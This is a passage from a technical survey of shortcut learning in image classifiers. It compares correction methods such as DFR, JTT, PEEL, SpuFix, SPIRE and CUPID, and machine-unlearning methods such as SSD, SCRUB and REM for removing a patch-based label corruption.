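| DFR | Background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
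| DFR | Object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | None | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | None | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

Every method that used labels for one shortcut reduced the gap for that shortcut but widened the gap for the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where another mole pops up when you hit one.

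The make-up of the subsamples helps explain why. With object labels only, subsampling keeps about 200 images for each combination of car and object. The object no longer predicts the car, but the background still matches the car in 95% of these images, and the network has only 800 images to learn the cars from. Subsampling with both object and background labels also stops the background from predicting the car, but it leaves about ten images in each of eight groups, which probably explains the fall in weighted accuracy to 71.1%.

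JTT has a similar problem without using any labels. After one epoch, the first network's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%, so most of its mistakes were on images with a conflicting background. About 95% of those images have a matching object, so counting them several times encourages the second network to use the object. By the second epoch, the first network agreed with the object about as often as with the background, and JTT then widened the background gap instead.

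DFR widened the other gap much less than subsampling did. Li and colleagues call last-layer retraining the more conservative choice because it removes less of the labelled shortcut but is less likely to strengthen an unlabelled one.

The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, though the evidence there is weaker. Repainting training images in random artistic styles reduced the network's dependence on texture but raised the Carton Gap from +30 to +36. Replacing backgrounds also raised it to +36, but a six-point rise amounts to only three carton images. Both methods leave the watermark visible, and repainting sometimes makes it clearer.

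Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each type of altered image and another classifier that sets the weight of each layer. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three gaps to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9. It requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance, and on UrbanCars it used masks of the cars and objects to swap backgrounds and objects between classes.

### Stronger shortcut or lost support?

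A wider gap does not necessarily mean that the network relies on the other shortcut more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this with a linear model that combines one core feature and several shortcuts. Each feature has a "salience", which for a shortcut that agrees with the label at rate $\rho_j$ is

$$s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

The classifier is right if the core feature is intact and

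$$s_c + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j > 0,$$

where $s_c$ is the salience of the core feature and the sums leave out any shortcut that training has made uninformative.

At the 95% rate in UrbanCars, each shortcut has a salience of about 2.9. Suppose the car has a salience of 2 (an invented number). When only the background conflicts, the total is 2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2, and the classifier is right because the object cancels out the background. If training then removes the object's influence, the total is 2 − 2.9 = −0.9, and the classifier is wrong, even though the background's influence hasn't changed. When both shortcuts conflict, removing the object's influence raises the total from −3.8 to −0.9, but the classifier is still wrong. The classifier is right on every group only if training removes both shortcuts.

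The UrbanCars results fit this account. After subsampling with object labels, accuracy was about equally low whether the object matched or not (gaps of −60.2 and −62.4), as expected if the network had stopped using the object. The joint gap was also smaller than after ordinary training. A real network might still come to rely more on the background, and the gaps alone cannot distinguish this from lost support.

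Alavi's model also predicts that removing more shortcuts never makes the worst group worse, and that removing all of them is unnecessary if the core feature outweighs those that remain. These results hold only if the chosen shortcuts are randomised in every training image. In simulations that edited only half the images, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Alavi reports the same general pattern in deep networks trained on images of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts.

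The paper's correction method, PEEL, finds edits that change the network's output, checks that they preserve the label, and retrains on the edited images. With the exact editing operations for each benchmark, PEEL did better than methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. One risk is that an automatic edit changes the core feature without anyone noticing. In one simulation with noiseless data, a single such error among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

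### Where a correction has to act

UrbanCars also allows a test of whether a fixed position makes a shortcut easier to remove inside the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a classifier on an image with and without a cue, such as the object beside the car. At layer l, they replace the activations at the cue's original location with those from the image without it, and let the remaining layers finish. Their measure of success is

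$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')},$$

where z(x) is the score for the predicted class on the original image, z(x′) is the score without the cue, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement removed the cue's whole effect.

Wang and Lu find that the cue's effect on the activations first spreads to other locations while $W_l$ is still high, and $W_l$ then collapses in later layers. Some spreading is expected, because each layer combines information from a larger part of the image than the layer before it. A fixed position therefore makes the cue easier to edit in the image or the early layers, but a local edit near the output may miss effects that have already spread. Their proposed correction chooses a layer for each image and still needs a mask of the cue.

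### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Many natural shortcuts have no fixed position. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all of ImageNet for objects that can make a classifier predict a class that isn't in the image. One was the bird feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. Several networks classified photographs of feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", even when a bee, which has its own class, was on the feeder.

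The search starts from the activations just before the last layer. Multiplying each one by its weight for "hummingbird" gives its contribution to that class's score. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these contributions vary most among the class's training images, and the score becomes

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant},$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component l. A person looked at ten components per class, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person had checked the results, 322 shortcut features in 230 classes remained.

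For 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs each that show the feature but not the class object, and named the dataset Spurious ImageNet. A network's score is the probability that it ranks a random real image of the class above a random image with only the shortcut, averaged over classes. A network that always ranked the real image higher would score 1. Every photograph in the dataset was misclassified by at least two of four chosen networks, so the score reflects how networks behave on difficult cases, not how often such mistakes occur.

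The correction, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the shortcut components S:

$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S}\max(\alpha_l(x), 0).$$

SpuFix needs no retraining. Neuhaus and colleagues apply it to another network by looking for the direction whose activations vary most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images. Dreyer and colleagues similarly used covariance to estimate a concept direction. The table shows the score before and after SpuFix.

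| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 |

SpuFix closed 36% of the distance to a perfect score in the network used for the search, but only 6% to 21% in the next three. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the first network and hardly at all in the others. Because SpuFix changes only the final score for one class, the network can still detect feeders.

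Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21k improved results much more than SpuFix did. ImageNet-21k has classes for some of the shortcut objects, including bird feeders, so pretraining could teach the network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. It also has many more images, which may account for some of the improvement.

*SpurLens* (2025) tested the same 100 classes on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. For the tench class, reeds were the cue associated with the largest gap in recognition, 22.0 points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Each gap is the largest among 32 candidate cues, so chance probably inflates it.

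### Adding and removing objects

Another way to reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut object is to change how often the object appears in the training data. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) did this with a method called SPIRE, using COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlines of the objects. When people were hidden in photographs that also showed a tennis racket, the classifier's prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time. The grey boxes that covered the people could have caused some of these changes. But on unedited photographs, the classifier detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and only 41.2% when nobody was.

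Suppose 200 training images include 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. SPIRE adds edited copies until each group has 90 images. To get 80 more images with only a racket, it removes the person from 40 images that show both and adds a racket to 40 that show neither. It makes 80 more images with only a person in the same way, with the two objects swapped. The presence of a person then doesn't predict whether there is a racket. The grey box that hides a removed object doesn't predict this either, because it appears in as many images with a racket as without one. If SPIRE had only hidden people in images with rackets, the grey box would have become a new shortcut.

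Plumb and colleagues varied the co-occurrence rate for 13 pairs of objects, using 2,000 training images each time. For five pairs, even a rate close to 100% caused little or no loss of accuracy on balanced data. For the other eight, the loss grew as the rate approached 0% or 100%, and SPIRE improved accuracy at 20% or below and at 80% or above. At 40% and 60%, none of the methods made much difference, probably because there was little shortcut to remove. A high rate did not prevent SPIRE from correcting the shortcut here, but SPIRE could edit images to create the missing combinations.

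On the full COCO dataset, SPIRE corrected 29 pairs at once. Average precision on balanced data rose only from 46.2 to 47.3, and the average gap between detecting an object with and without the object it usually appears with shrank by 14.2%. In a separate task of distinguishing runways from streets, where aeroplanes were the shortcut, SPIRE raised balanced average precision from 48.9 to 83.2. Aeroplanes also vary in form and position, so such variation doesn't necessarily make a shortcut hard to remove.

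A version of SPIRE adds or removes a person by moving the activations across a linear classifier's boundary, which requires no outlines. For tennis rackets, it reduced the detection gap by 9.1%, compared with 31.3% for image editing. It did better than image editing on false detections when a person was present, reducing that gap by 44.9% compared with 27.3%. So a single direction captured part of the effect of people, despite their varied appearance.

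### The size and position of the core object

Dependence on a shortcut also varies with how visible the core feature is. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, resized them, and pasted them onto their original background or a random one. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on these 224×224-pixel images with the object in the centre, then in the top right corner.

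| Object size | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 45.8 / 36.7 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| 84 × 84 | 62.2 / 56.8 | 23.4 / 24.2 |
| 112 × 112 | 72.4 / 70.2 | 55.9 / 55.6 |

Size mattered much more than position, though shrinking an object also removes detail. At the largest size, moving the object to the corner made almost no difference on a random background. A correction tested only on large, central objects could therefore seem to work better than it does.

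Fatima and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on a mixture of mostly easier images. Accuracy on the hardest groups, with small objects on random backgrounds, rose from 16.5% to 57.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. DFR reached 59.8% and JTT only 46.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on such images rather than from a special method.

### Comparing watermarks, objects and backgrounds

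In their ImageNet experiment, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of the same ResNet-50 against each shortcut separately. Retraining with random watermarks closed 77% of the IN-W Gap, whereas retraining with replaced backgrounds closed 10% of the background gap. This fits the hypothesis that a more constant feature is easier to remove. But the random watermarks closely resembled the one in the test, which gave that correction an advantage, and the two gaps measure different things.

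*MiMu* (2025) compares how much networks rely on background and watermark shortcuts. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, training with a background shortcut harmed performance more than training with a watermark. This suggests that there may be less reliance on the watermark to remove, and that a feature that looks more constant is not necessarily a stronger shortcut.

In UrbanCars, a background and an object each co-occur with the class at the same rate. Given labels for both shortcuts, GroupDRO closed 29% of the background gap and 68% of the object gap, while DFR closed 30% and 38%. The object was easier to remove, but its consistency may not be the reason, since both shortcuts vary in appearance and each stays in the same part of the image. The difference in size may be a better explanation, because the background covers far more of the image.

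## A small patch when only some of the marked images are known

Deleting the marked images and retraining only works if someone has found all of them. In the invented example of the stamped cows, a developer who deleted 160 of the 200 stamped photographs would leave 40 in the training set, and the stamp would still appear only on cows. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with images that have both a mark and a wrong label.

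Goel and colleagues use "corrective machine unlearning" to mean removing the effect of bad training data when only part of it is known. In privacy cases, the person who asks for deletion specifies the data. Here the developer has probably checked a random sample of a large dataset, so the known bad images are a random sample of all the bad ones. Goel and colleagues also assume that the developer doesn't know what is wrong with the images, so the developer can't just cover the mark.

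### Two kinds of bad data

In one experiment, 1% of the training images had a white patch in the lower right corner that covered 0.3% of the image. All the images with the patch had the same label, regardless of what the photograph showed. A network trained on this data tends to give that label to any image with the patch.

In the other experiment, Goel and colleagues took two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels of half the images in each. The network then confuses the two classes, but the mislabelled images have no patch or other visual mark in common.

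They ran both experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9 and on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. For each, they varied the share of bad images that were identified from 10% to 100%, and measured test accuracy separately on the affected images (those with a patch, or those from the two confused classes) and on all the others.

### Methods that keep training on the remaining images

Many approximate unlearning methods try to change the network's answers on the forget set F while preserving them on the retain set R. NegGrad+, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, used as a baseline, does this by minimising

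$$\frac{\beta}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell(f(x;w),y)\;-\;\frac{1-\beta}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(f(x;w),y),$$

where w stands for the network's weights. This lowers the loss on the retain set (gradient descent) and raises it on the forget set (gradient ascent). The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the second term can overwhelm the first. Kurmanji and colleagues found that training quickly broke down when β was small, and they used 0.9999 for their experiments on the full CIFAR-10.

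Their own method, SCRUB, uses a teacher and a student. Both start as copies of the original network, but only the student's weights change. Let d(x; w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's class probabilities for image x, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. SCRUB minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{R} d(x;w)+\frac{\gamma}{|R|}\sum_{R}\ell(f(x;w),y)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{F} d(x;w).$$

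The student learns to imitate the teacher on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. The middle term is ordinary training on the retain set. Optimising all the terms at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates passes over the forget set and the retain set, then ends with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, restrict which weights can change. They compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to each weight and make a mask

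$$m_i = 1 \text{ if } \left|\frac{\partial \ell_F}{\partial w_i}\right| \ge t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Setting the threshold t to the median leaves half of the weights free to change. SalUn then gives each forget-set image a random wrong label y′ and adjusts the free weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\ell(f(x;w),y')\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\ell(f(x;w),y)\right].$$

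In the patch experiment, the recorded label is already incorrect. The label y′ is "wrong" only in that it differs from the recorded label, so by chance it is occasionally the correct one.

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, with a complete forget set. When they removed 10% of the training images, SalUn's results differed from those of exact retraining by an average of 1.15 points over four measures, compared with 7.15 for random relabelling without a mask. It isn't clear that SalUn's choice of weights explains the smaller difference. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) disputes that explanation for the removal of whole classes, based on experiments that compare SalUn's mask with random ones.

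When the forget set is incomplete, though, close agreement with retraining is not a good sign, because all three methods train on a retain set that still contains the marked images nobody has found. Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have the patch and the developer has found 50. With β at 0.9999, the other 450 have a total weight of about 0.009 in the NegGrad+ objective, and the 50 found have 0.0001. If the network treats all the patched images alike, the pressure to keep the link between patch and label is about 90 times as strong as the pressure to break it. A smaller β would change the balance but could make training unstable.

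### Selective synaptic dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) proposes selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which involves no further training. SSD assumes that some weights matter much more for the forget set than for the training data in general, and shrinks those weights.

The importance of weight i for a set of images S is the average squared gradient

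$$I_{S,i} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x;w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right],$$

which is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. SSD computes this for the whole training set D and for the forget set F. If $I_{F,i}$ is more than k times $I_{D,i}$, it replaces the weight with

$$w_i' = \min\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_{D,i}}{I_{F,i}},\,1\right) w_i.$$

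All other weights stay the same. For example, with k = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 100 times as important for the forget set as for the training set shrinks to a hundredth of its size, while a weight that is only twice as important doesn't change.

SalUn's mask uses gradients from the forget set alone, so it can select weights that matter just as much for every other image. SSD's ratio is meant to avoid this.

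### What happened to the patch and to the confused classes

Goel and colleagues tested SSD, SCRUB, retraining from scratch on the retain set, fine-tuning the original network on the retain set, and BadT. BadT trains the network to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original network on everything else. Goel and colleagues did not test NegGrad+ or SalUn.

Retraining gave the highest accuracy on patched test images when every patched image was identified, but it brought no improvement over the original network when less than 80% were. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and BadT also did poorly. SSD restored accuracy on patched images even when only 10% (50 images) were identified.

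On the confused classes, retraining improved steadily as the share of bad images that were known rose, but SSD never did better than the original network. None of the five methods corrected both problems when 80% or less of the bad images were known.

SSD also damaged the network. The table shows accuracy on unaffected test images before unlearning and the change afterward in percentage points, averaged over the different shares of marked images that were identified.

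| Method | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-100, patch | CIFAR-10, confusion | CIFAR-100, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.5 | 73.8 | 92.4 | 74.4 |
| Retraining | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| BadT | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| SCRUB | +0.7 | +0.1 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| SSD | −8.9 | −3.3 | −1.6 | −5.4 |

A nine-point loss on CIFAR-10 is large for removing a patch that affected 1% of the training images. SSD is quick, taking under two minutes compared with 50 for retraining, but its results depend heavily on its two settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each share of marked images identified and kept the best. They gave equal weight to accuracy on a validation set and to the share of identified images whose predicted label changed, so a developer could apply the same rule without knowing the correct labels.

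The number of classes matters too. Goel and colleagues repeated the patch experiment on PCam, a set of microscope images labelled by whether they show cancer metastases. SCRUB also worked here when only a small share of the marked images was identified. Moving the model away from a wrong label leaves only one other answer when there are two classes, but nine when there are ten.

### Why retraining leaves the patch intact

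Finding 80% of 500 patched images leaves 100 in the training set. That is enough for a network to learn the patch from scratch, since Goel and colleagues saw much the same pattern when only 100 training images (0.2%) had the patch to begin with.

Deleting some of the patched images also doesn't make the patch a less reliable sign of the label, because all 500 had the same label and so do the remaining 100. The same was true of Bacha and George's coloured square.

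Label confusion works differently, because each deletion shifts the balance towards the correct label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and 2,500 of them are labelled as dogs. If the developer identifies and deletes 1,000 of these, the training set has 1,500 cats with the wrong label and 2,500 with the right one. The classifier should therefore improve gradually as more of the mislabelled images are deleted.

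Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain the difference by regularity, their term for how similar the corrupted images are to one another. A network can learn a shared pattern from a few examples and apply it to new images. When labels are wrong at random, the leftover errors mostly affect the mislabeled images themselves.

### Why dampening can work from a small sample

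The same property helps SSD. If the patch always looks the same and appears in the same place, SSD should select much the same weights from 50 patched images as from 500. SSD also doesn't train on the retain set, so the model can't relearn the patch from the 450 unidentified images.

Goel and colleagues checked the importance ratios behind this explanation. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 in the patch experiment, while the highest ratio in the confusion experiment was below 200. They conclude that the link between patch and label depends on a few weights, while the effect of confused labels is spread over many. The histograms support this, but a ratio near 200 is still unusually high, so the difference may be one of degree.

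A simple calculation shows what the ratio depends on. Suppose a weight matters only for marked images, and equally for each of them. If a share p of the training set has the mark, the weight's importance over the whole training set is p times its importance over any sample of marked images. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{I_{F,i}}{I_{D,i}} = \frac{1}{p},$$

whether the developer has found a tenth of the marked images or all of them. With p at 1%, the ratio is 100. (Goel and colleagues describe the comparison as one with the retain set, which contains fewer marked images, so their ratios can be higher.)

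This helps when the sample is small but is a problem when the shortcut is common. If every image of one CIFAR-10 class has a mark, p is 10% and the ratio can't exceed 10. If half of all the training images have it, the ratio can't exceed 2, and SSD would have to shrink weights that are barely more important for the forget set than for everything else. SSD worked with a patch on 1% of the images, but it may therefore not work with a stamp on every image of a cow.

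The calculation also suggests that SSD could handle some variation in the mark. Suppose the mark comes in ten equally common versions, each with its own weights. A random sample of 50 marked images would almost certainly include most of the versions, and each version's weights would still have a ratio of 1/p, because their importance falls by the same factor in the sample and in the training set. By contrast, projecting out a single average direction left 90% of the squared shift in the earlier example with ten axes. SSD would have more trouble if nearly every marked image were different, since the sample would miss the weights used for the other images. None of the experiments here tests this.

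### Later methods

Goel and colleagues' negative result is no longer the most recent, since SSD had succeeded with the patch by 2024. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data is known, a claim that SSD's success had already shown to be too general.

*Potion* (2024) builds on SSD. It changes more and more weights until the network's accuracy on the forget set, measured against the wrong labels, falls below a threshold, which indicates that the patch has lost its effect. This avoids guessing the settings in advance. But the method relies on the patch's effect being concentrated in a few weights, and Schoepf and colleagues found that it severely damaged the network when the corrupted images had nothing in common.

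Their own method, REM, is designed to work for both kinds of corruption. It accepts that training on the retain set will bring the patch back, and tries to control where in the network that happens:

1. Add new, randomly initialised units to the network.
2. Raise the loss on the forget set using only the original units, with a more stable relative of gradient ascent called negative preference optimisation (NPO).
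3. Train the enlarged network on all the training images to repair the damage, while continuing to apply NPO to the original units. Each image uses its own random selection of the new units, except that all the identified images share one selection.
4. Delete the new units.

The shared selection gives the network an easy place to store the link between patch and label, and NPO discourages the original units from relearning it. In a test where half of the patched images were identified, the original units initially gave the wrong label for 99% of the corrupted images. After five passes of unlearning, this fell to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

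Schoepf and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images and three types of corruption: random wrong labels, two confused classes, and a patch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over these types and over the share of corrupted images identified, from 10% to 100%. The middle column gives accuracy on the corrupted images, measured against their correct labels.

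| Method | Corrupted images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 |
| BadT | 46.2 | 90.2 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Plain gradient ascent, which many researchers had considered a weak baseline, did better on the corrupted images than retraining or SCRUB. It doesn't use the retain set, so it can't relearn the patch from those images. However, gradient ascent did much worse on random wrong labels than on the patch, a difference the averages don't show.

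REM's lead was smaller with a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers. The product of the two accuracies was 73% for REM, 67% for gradient ascent and 56% for retraining. Schoepf also co-wrote the SSD paper, so much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams. REM needs the training data, which SSD no longer needs once it has calculated the importances.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) removes that requirement. It uses a small set of corrupted images to estimate how learning the corruption changes the network's weights, and subtracts that change. The paper reports that this works for random label errors as well as for marks with a consistent pattern.

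Knowing every marked image doesn't guarantee removal either. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that gives each method a complete forget set, found that success still varied considerably with the type of corruption and its settings.

### Constancy of appearance cuts both ways

These experiments suggest that a mark that always looks the same is harder to remove by deletion when the list of marked images is incomplete, because the model can relearn it from a few leftover examples. But the same consistency seems to make the mark easier to remove by finding and shrinking particular weights.

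The evidence is weaker than it looks from the contrast between the two experiments. The confused classes have no mark, so they are not a variable version of the patch. Instead, the network learns the wrong meaning for the core features. On CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues also corrupted ten times as many images in the confusion experiment as in the patch experiment, though the numbers were equal on CIFAR-100. Schoepf and colleagues' three levels of regularity don't test a variable mark either, because only the highest level includes a visible mark. A direct test would compare the fixed patch with one that changes in colour, shape or position, using the same number of images, the same wrong label and the same shares of marked images identified.

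The wrong labels also make this patch different from most shortcuts. If a photograph of a dog has another class's label, the network can't fit that label by recognising the dog, so training pushes it strongly towards learning the patch. When a stamped image of a cow is labelled correctly, the network could learn to recognise the cow instead of the stamp. Deleting the marked images also does less harm here, because the training set loses nothing useful when a mislabelled photograph is removed.

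If the mark is constant, the developer may also be able to use the known images to find the rest. Goel and colleagues note that this could be impossible with a small sample, high-dimensional images and a mark that is hard to detect. A white patch that never moves is easier to find, and the developer could search for it with a concept direction, as Pahde and colleagues successfully did for band-aids. If the search recovered the missing 450 images, the developer could go back to deletion and retraining.

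## Waterbirds backgrounds: a shortcut that looks different in every image

In Waterbirds, the landscape behind the bird matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, the same rate as each shortcut in UrbanCars. But the landscape varies from image to image, so one waterbird may have a lake behind it and another may have the open sea. The landscape also fills the rest of the frame around the bird.

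Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species, and the landscapes from Places, a collection of scenes. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

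Deleting the aligned images would reverse this shortcut instead of removing it. In the 240 images left, every landbird would be over water and every waterbird over land, so the background would predict the label perfectly. Deleting images until all four groups were the same size would leave only 224.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) varied the share of conflicting images in each class while keeping the training set the same size. The table shows the test accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

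| Conflicting images in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 98 | 84 | 83 |
| 25% | 99 | 95 | 74 | 90 |
| 5% | 99 | 78 | 46 | 91 |
| 0% | 99 | 34 | 22 | 94 |

So a higher co-occurrence rate made the shortcut stronger, as it did for the digits in CIFAR-10 images. But even with no conflicting images in training, the network classified 22% to 34% of conflicting images correctly, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues' networks got none of the worst group right on Dominoes. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had also learned core features. It may have learned some of these from ImageNet, and some landscapes may be ambiguous, such as a forest beside a pond.

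Correction is also harder without conflicting images. In *Automated Background Swapping*, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% with the full training set to 27.6% with only the aligned images.

### Forgetting a class in a biased network

In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a network that relies on a shortcut has to forget a whole class. The forget set contains every training image of that class, and the network should stop recognising the class.

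The experiments used ResNet-50 networks and three datasets: Waterbirds, BAR and Biased NICO++. BAR has photographs of actions that usually happen in a particular kind of place. Biased NICO++ pairs animals with common settings, such as cows with grass and lizards with rock.

The networks learned aligned images before conflicting ones. Kwon and colleagues then applied NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent. The loss rose much further on conflicting images than on aligned ones, so the images the network had learned most easily were the hardest to forget. The loss on conflicting images then fell sharply, and Kwon and colleagues report that accuracy on these images improved, although they belonged to the class the network was supposed to forget. A linear probe for the shortcut feature also became much less accurate. They conclude that the network had forgotten the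 shortcut instead of the class, and call this "shortcut unlearning".

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is

$$s = w_b b + w_c c,$$

where b is 3 over water and −3 over land, c is 1 for every waterbird, and both weights start at 1. A positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on water scores 4, and one on land scores −2, so the model gets the second one wrong.

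If 99.5% of the waterbirds are on water, the average of b over the class is 2.97, about three times the average of c, so the quickest way to lower the class's average score is to reduce $w_b$ about three times as fast as $w_c$. When $w_b$ reaches zero, $w_c$ is still about 0.66. Every waterbird then scores about 0.66, and the model correctly classifies the waterbirds on land that it used to get wrong.

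However, NegGrad raises the loss, not the average score. The usual loss has a larger gradient for images that the network gets wrong, here the conflicting ones. If there are enough of them, gradient ascent strengthens the background's influence, because that raises their loss. The model then forgets waterbirds on land and keeps recognising those on water. In this example, that happens when 5% of the waterbirds are on land, but not when 0.5% are.

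### Directing the forgetting at the bird

Kwon and colleagues' method, CUPID, tries to separate the core feature from the shortcut before unlearning. It has three stages.

First, it splits the forget set by the sharpness of the loss, which is how much an image's loss rises after a small change to the network's weights θ in the worst direction:

$$\omega(x) = L\left(\theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta,x)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta,x)\rVert},\,x\right) - L(\theta,x).$$

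Aligned images tend to have low sharpness because the network fits them with a pattern that works for many images. Conflicting images tend to have higher sharpness. CUPID uses the sharpest 5% of the forget set to represent the core feature and the rest to represent the shortcut. At the small step size used here, sharpness is roughly proportional to the gradient's length, so this stage mostly selects images that the network fits poorly.

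Second, it divides the weights. For each weight, it computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[H_{ii}],$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the sharpest images. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. The half of the weights with the highest values become the core part of the network, and the others become the shortcut part.

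Third, it splits the gradient. Let $g_f$ be the average gradient over the whole forget set and $g_c$ the average over the sharpest images. The core component is the projection

$$g_{\text{proj}} = \frac{g_f \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c,$$

and the remainder, $g_f - g_{\text{proj}}$, is the shortcut component. CUPID applies the first to the core weights, multiplied by sharpness, and the second to the shortcut weights.

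The table shows the percentage of test images from the forgotten class that each network still recognised, so lower is better. Exact retraining would give 0% in every case. DELETE is another recent unlearning method, and SalUn and BadT are the methods described in the discussion of the patch.

| Method | Waterbirds, aligned | Waterbirds, conflicting | BAR, all | NICO++, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
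| NegGrad | 45.2 | 1.8 | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Random relabelling | 18.7 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 25.6 |
| BadT | 89.2 | 22.9 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| SalUn | 27.7 | 2.4 | 54.0 | 50.9 |
| DELETE | 17.5 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 23.0 |
| CUPID | 12.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Kwon and colleagues report accuracy on the better-remembered group, which they call "worst-group accuracy", and the accuracy gap between the groups. The table is based on the assumption that the better-remembered group is the aligned one, as the averages on the training images imply.

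The results clearly show that aligned images are harder to forget. The reported improvement on conflicting images does not appear in these results, because almost all the networks no longer recognised many of those images after unlearning.

CUPID's advantage is largest on BAR and NICO++, but it also had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the remaining classes in those datasets, 5.7 and 4.3 points below retraining, respectively. The test is less informative on Waterbirds because there are only two classes, so once waterbirds are removed, a network that labels every bird a landbird gets a perfect score.

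The choice of images for the core feature is also imprecise. If only 0.5% of a class conflicts with the shortcut, conflicting images can make up at most a tenth of the sharpest 5%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that this group mixes both kinds of image, but found that 5% worked better than a stricter threshold. Multiplying by sharpness reduced the share of the forgotten Waterbirds class that CUPID still recognised in the test set from 17.8% to 6.0%.

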